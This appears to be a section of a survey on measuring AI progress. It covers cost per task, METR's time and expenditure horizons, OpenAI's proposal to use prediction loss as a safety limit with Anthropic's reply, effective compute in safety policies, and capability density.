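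ARC Prize also reports cost per task, which puts very different runs on the same scale. On ARC-AGI-1, the cheaper run of the o3 preview scored 15 points higher than the version of o3 that OpenAI later sold, but it cost 400 times as much per task. Neither is better on both score and cost, so the choice between them depends on whether the extra points are worth the higher price.

Erol and colleagues proposed combining cost and score into a single figure, the cost of a correct answer:

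cost of one attempt / chance of success.

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time averages 50 cents per correct answer, while one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time averages $1.25. The cheaper model is better value if correct answers can be recognised at no cost and repeated attempts are independent. Otherwise the more reliable model may be better value. The same calculation can include a human expert, so that each problem goes to the model or person that can solve it at the lowest cost.

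Some evaluators count tokens instead of dollars. Token counts don't change when a company cuts its prices, and they can be used for models without a public price. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so equal token budgets can cost very different amounts. A token limit can also keep a test hard enough to be useful. METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon.

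### Did higher spending buy longer time horizons?

If each new model achieves a longer time horizon only by using more computation per task, further gains will eventually become too expensive to be useful. In December 2025, Ord examined this by calculating an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it. Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against cost for several models, rather than METR's total spending, because some runs continued long after performance had levelled off.

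On that chart, human engineers cost at least $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. At its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person, and still failed half the time.

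Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in test-time compute had driven part of METR's trend. But the correlation was weak and came from a small group of models. Ord also suspected that the chart overstated OpenAI's prices, which METR had estimated from o1's prices. He did not plot hourly cost against release date.

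Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising cost per task is no cause for concern by itself, because a larger task takes more work whoever does it. If an old model did tasks that take a human one hour for $10 and a new one does four-hour tasks for $40, the cost per task has quadrupled but is the same relative to a human's. A developer could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely, but progress that depends on spending a growing fraction of the human cost stops being economical once the model costs as much as the human.

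Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so the two sides mostly agree on what to measure but disagree about what happened. Redwood Research suspects that during 2025 new models mainly extended the range of tasks they could do at a small fraction of human cost. It allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required far more computation. But its charts illustrate the argument with invented data, so they can't show that this happened.

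Results on short questions support Ord's position. In another analysis, Ord separated the gain from reinforcement learning from the gain from letting the trained model reason for longer. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME. The AIME figure reflects gains of 45 points from longer reasoning and 4 from training, but Ord warns that drawing a straight trend line so close to the maximum score makes the split look more uneven than it is.

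MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given test-time budget, and that performance levelled off in every period it examined. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much test-time compute. A 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which METR quotes, attributes the gains between generations mostly to newer models succeeding on more tasks and more reliably, and less to greater efficiency.

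Extra spending therefore explains some of the rise in time horizons, but not all of it, because older models stop improving before they match the newer ones' results. Its share is still uncertain. A good estimate would need the measured hourly cost of successive models at their time horizons, which neither Ord's analysis nor Redwood Research's argument provides.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost from the start. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gives better value, and above it the person does. In symbols, it is the largest x for which

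s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x),

where s_A and s_H are the improvements that x dollars buy from the agent and from people. A crossing exists because agents tend to make quick early gains and then stall, while people continue to find improvements. Running the agent again doesn't get round this if it can find only certain kinds of improvement, because the second run has fewer of them left to find.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that six of their improvements had taken about 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or around 14 hours for each percent. A language model that estimated the effort behind every contribution gave 10 hours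 per percent, which METR raised to 16 because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own figures. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 for each 1% speedup.

Six models then worked alone for up to five days, each spending up to about $10,000 on tokens and chips. METR timed their claimed improvements again, since a lucky run can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300.

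METR repeated the calculation for these two models with human prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per percent. Each result gives a point on the model's own curve. For example, at a human price of $2,500 per percent, a horizon of $3,300 means that Opus 4.8 had achieved a speedup of 1.32% (3,300/2,500) after spending $3,300. The table uses these points to compare the models at three budgets. Where no point falls on a budget, the nearest points bound the speedup, because a model's best result can't get worse as it spends more.

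| Budget | Speedup, GPT-5.5 | Speedup, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $160 | 0.16% | Less than 0.16% |
| $3,300 | 0.92% to 0.94% | 1.32% |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | 1.32% to 1.44% |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead at $160, but with one run per model, that lead could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead at $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from its last $7,000, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped it catch up.

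The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work. At $1,000 per percent, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR considers its estimate of human effort very uncertain and probably too low, because it leaves out background reading and discussion. The agents used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient harness would reduce the cost without greatly changing the expenditure horizon, since the models would still run out of ideas.

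Some of the agents' improvements were also less useful than their timings suggest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data but rejected its trick of freezing part of the network just before the target loss, because the trick was too specific to this contest. Most of the other changes adjusted settings and would help little in training other models.

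These results cover agents working alone on one small problem, and a person assisted by an agent might do much better than either alone. Both leading models in the test now have stronger successors. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. According to METR's survey, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's cost would still be a useful measure. If a person needs $5,000 for a result that an agent achieves for $500, the ratio is 10, and it can keep rising however far ahead the agent gets.

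## Prediction loss, effective compute and capability density

Time horizons and costs describe what a finished model does, regardless of how it was made. Other measures keep the idea of scale but try to correct it. The most direct is prediction loss, which larger models and longer training runs were meant to lower. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods, and capability density makes a similar adjustment to parameter count.

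### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. He calls it log-perplexity, which is the same quantity because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce major mathematical results in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76. The LessWrong user gw guesses in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model from the same pretraining run. The three losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, as if each model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.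 They aren't comparable with the losses near 2 from the Chinchilla formula, because code is more predictable than most text and the tokenizers differ.

Pachocki's main argument for loss is that it stays useful as models improve. The benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by GPT-4, while researchers have tracked loss throughout. He also proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

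### Loss and reasoning

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December by comparing loss and ability. His comparison covers part of the long period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

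| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without long reasoning. Between them, a drop of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of 10 points. At that rate, the drop of 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3 would be worth less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

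Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of his own proposal that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its perplexity. Loss misses this gain because researchers measure it on a fixed text, where the base model cannot write out intermediate steps, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use those steps well.

The second premise behind judging models by scale was that lower loss means better performance on tasks. On this evidence, the premise still holds reasonably well between models with similar post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The premise fails by a wide margin when post-training differs.

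It is also hard to say how much of the 2026 progress in mathematics came from lower loss. Pachocki's account suggests a close link, since the results began when OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. But reinforcement learning and test-time compute were improving over the same years, and thezvi points out that when two things both improve over time, their correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other.

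Because of the gap between loss and ability, a safety limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two further objections from Anthropic. Companies under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so these objections apply mostly to a limit based only on loss.

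### Comparing losses between developers

Microsoft soon published a loss of 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2 Base, which it had tested on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that the two were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer.

Most developers use different tokenizers, and then losses per token can rank models in the wrong order. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives the model fewer but harder predictions. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead:

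bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Dividing a model's loss per token by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from natural-log units (nats) to bits. Dividing again by the average token length in bytes gives bits per byte, which can be compared across models because the text is the same for all of them. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.90 with tokens that average 5. The first model's loss is about 0.29 bits per byte and the second's is about 0.26, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

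| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Model A looks better per token, but model B predicts the text better.

The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the change. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.878 in the old tokenizer's units. That adjustment is nearly as large as GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o, so some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could come from the tokenizer change. The change can't explain the more recent fall, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

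Bits per byte can also be measured on any text. A model will do better on text that resembles its training data, and a developer can improve its score by adding more such data. Pachocki reported results on code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, and he concedes that code would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. If OpenAI trains on other parts of its codebase, its models also have an advantage over Microsoft's on this test. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also caution that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. For example, a model can predict a common misconception very well.

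OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. If per-token loss has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Much of that error cancels when researchers compare the models, because they all predict the same text. A random error of 0.006 is also far too small to produce a fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which thezvi considers possible but doubtful.

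### The faster fall since early 2026

METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The estimate depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

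A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would need almost three years at the old one. A forecast of when OpenAI will reach Pachocki's next window therefore depends almost entirely on whether the recent pace continues.

gw argues that METR should have started from a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a larger run with the compute that had built up in the meantime. On this view the steep line is mostly a backlog clearing. OpenAI's own account is similar, since it credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only in smaller part to automation, though AI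 has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

The longer average also supports gw. Loss fell from 0.99 at the launch of ChatGPT to 0.76 about four years later, or by nearly 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is about 2.7 times that average. METR's ratio is much higher, at 7.1, because the slower rate in it comes from an unusually flat period, while the four-year average includes the recent fall. Anthropic's curve fits the same reading. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

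Neither Epoch AI's general capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend at the time OpenAI's loss does. In December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of tokens, and its gains in 2026 more from pretraining, the total could have risen at a fairly steady rate. This explanation fits Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 well, but nobody has yet measured the two contributions separately for the 2026 models.

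### How researchers estimate effective compute

Effective compute is the training compute that an older, reference method would need to match a model's result. If C is the compute a developer actually used and A is an efficiency multiplier, then

effective compute = A × C.

To estimate A, researchers train a family of reference models with different amounts of compute and fit a curve that relates compute to loss. They then measure the new model's loss on the same text, use the curve to find how much compute a reference model would need to reach that loss, and divide that amount by the compute the new model used.

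Effective compute is calculated from the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the floor that even a perfect predictor would have. With the corrected constants for the Chinchilla formula and the best split between model size and data, avoidable loss falls as C^−0.178, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Suppose the reference method leaves 0.30 of avoidable loss after 10²⁵ FLOP and a new method leaves 0.25 with the same compute. The multiplier is (0.30/0.25)^(1/0.178), or about 2.8, so the new model's effective compute is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

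Nobody knows the floor for real text, which Pachocki lists as another weakness of perplexity. The next table shows how much the floor affects the estimated increase in effective compute when the loss on OpenAI's test falls from 0.91 to 0.76. Each row assumes a different floor. The exponent comes from models trained on other text, so the results are only illustrations.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at 0.91 | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
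| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 4 times |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 7 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 125 times |

The closer prediction loss gets to its floor, the more each small reduction matters, so a slower fall in loss wouldn't show that progress had slowed.

Efficiency estimates predate large language models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020) describes OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, had halved every 16 months since 2012, a factor of about 1.7 a year. In translation, the transformer beat a three-year-old design with 61 times less compute, or nearly a factor of four a year. For recent AI models, Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly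 ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

Kaplan's December article contains a sign of such progress. According to IT之家, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models were therefore trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 and fell below the threshold in California's law.

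A single multiplier can mislead because a method's advantage can change with scale. Suppose avoidable loss falls as C^−0.15 with the reference method and as C^−0.18 with a new one, and the two are equal at 10²⁰ FLOP. To match the new method, the reference method would need 2.5 times as much compute when the new one uses 10²² FLOP, and ten times as much when it uses 10²⁵. A developer who measured the gain on small models would greatly underestimate it for a large one.

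The multiplier also depends on whether models are matched on loss or on capability. o3 has only 2 to 4% more effective compute than GPT-4o when matched on loss, assuming a loss floor between 0.40 and 0.60. On Ho and colleagues' capability index, however, o3 at high effort scores 0.74 units above GPT-4o. At the Llama models' rate of 0.28 to 0.46 units per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4o would have needed 40 to 440 times its compute to match o3. This estimate extrapolates a long way from another company's models, and some of o3's score comes from working longer on each answer, but no plausible correction would reduce the multiplier from 40 to the 1.04 obtained from loss.

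Better data also raise the multiplier, which is one reason Epoch AI considers the common name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. For a model distilled from a teacher, the calculation attributes the whole compute saving to better methods and omits the compute used to train the teacher.

### Effective compute in safety policies

AI companies once used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new evaluation after every fourfold increase during training. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from the same year, set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for a sixfold one. This made sense when ability came mostly from pretraining, because a company could track loss during the run, convert it into effective compute, and stop to test the model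 before it far surpassed any already tested.

Reasoning models weakened this approach, because a company could make a model much more capable after pretraining with little change in loss. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had partly anticipated this. Google DeepMind's policy also called for testing after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's 2024 revision added a trigger for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced the twofold interval with rules about deployment, which cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and separately list distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Anthropic reorganised its policy in 2026 around regular risk reports.

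Kaplan's own proposal for pacing AI development reflects the shift away from parameter count and training compute. According to IT之家, he would combine capability benchmarks taken after post-training with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

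### Capability density

Capability density corrects the parameter count. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Densing Law of LLMs* and defined it as

density = effective parameter count / actual parameter count,

where the effective parameter count is the size a model from a reference family would need to get the same benchmark score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

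Finding the effective parameter count requires two fitted curves. The researchers trained a series of small reference models and fitted the first curve, which relates model size and training data to loss on benchmark answers. The second curve, which is S-shaped, relates that loss to the benchmark score. To evaluate a new model, they used the curves in reverse, converting its score to a loss and the loss to a parameter count.

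They then plotted density against release date for open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, increasing roughly 11-fold a year. If that trend held exactly, a model with 6.5 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion from a year earlier. The trend describes the rapid improvement of small models well, though it is doubtful that it should be called a law. It also gives developers a way to think about how much ability fits into a phone's memory.

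One difficulty is that density rises with overtraining, even without any improvement in method, because the reference family has a fixed amount of training data. Suppose every reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, equal losses give equal scores, and the corrected Chinchilla formula replaces both curves. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.02. A reference model would need about 23 billion parameters to match it, so the smaller model has a density of 2.9. The smaller model uses the same method as the reference family, but it trained on 15 times as much text and took about five times as much compute to train as the 23-billion-parameter model.

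In the same example, the reference family's loss can't go below 1.90 with 1 trillion tokens, however large the model. The formula predicts 1.89 for a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, so no reference model could match it and its density has no finite value. Well before that point, a small change in the score produces a large change in the effective parameter count. The actual reference models each had fewer than a billion parameters, so estimating the effective size of any modern model requires extrapolating far beyond them.

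The capability density of a mixture-of-experts model also depends on whether its actual size is counted in active or total parameters. If Inkling Small performed like a 60-billion-parameter reference model, its density would be 5 by active parameters and 0.2 by total parameters.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Xiao and colleagues used tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Small models have improved quickly in these areas, and their training data may contain similar questions. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the reference, VibeThinker-3B would have a density of over 200 on AIME 2026 but a far lower one on graduate-level science.

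On obscure facts, density has barely grown. In Li's test, doubling a model's size adds about 4.8 percentage points to its score. If density on that test doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.4 points a month, but Li measured a rise of only 0.13 points. The 3.5-month doubling therefore describes certain benchmarks over a certain period. A buyer who needs a model with broad factual knowledge shouldn't expect one that is one-eleventh the size to replace it a year later.
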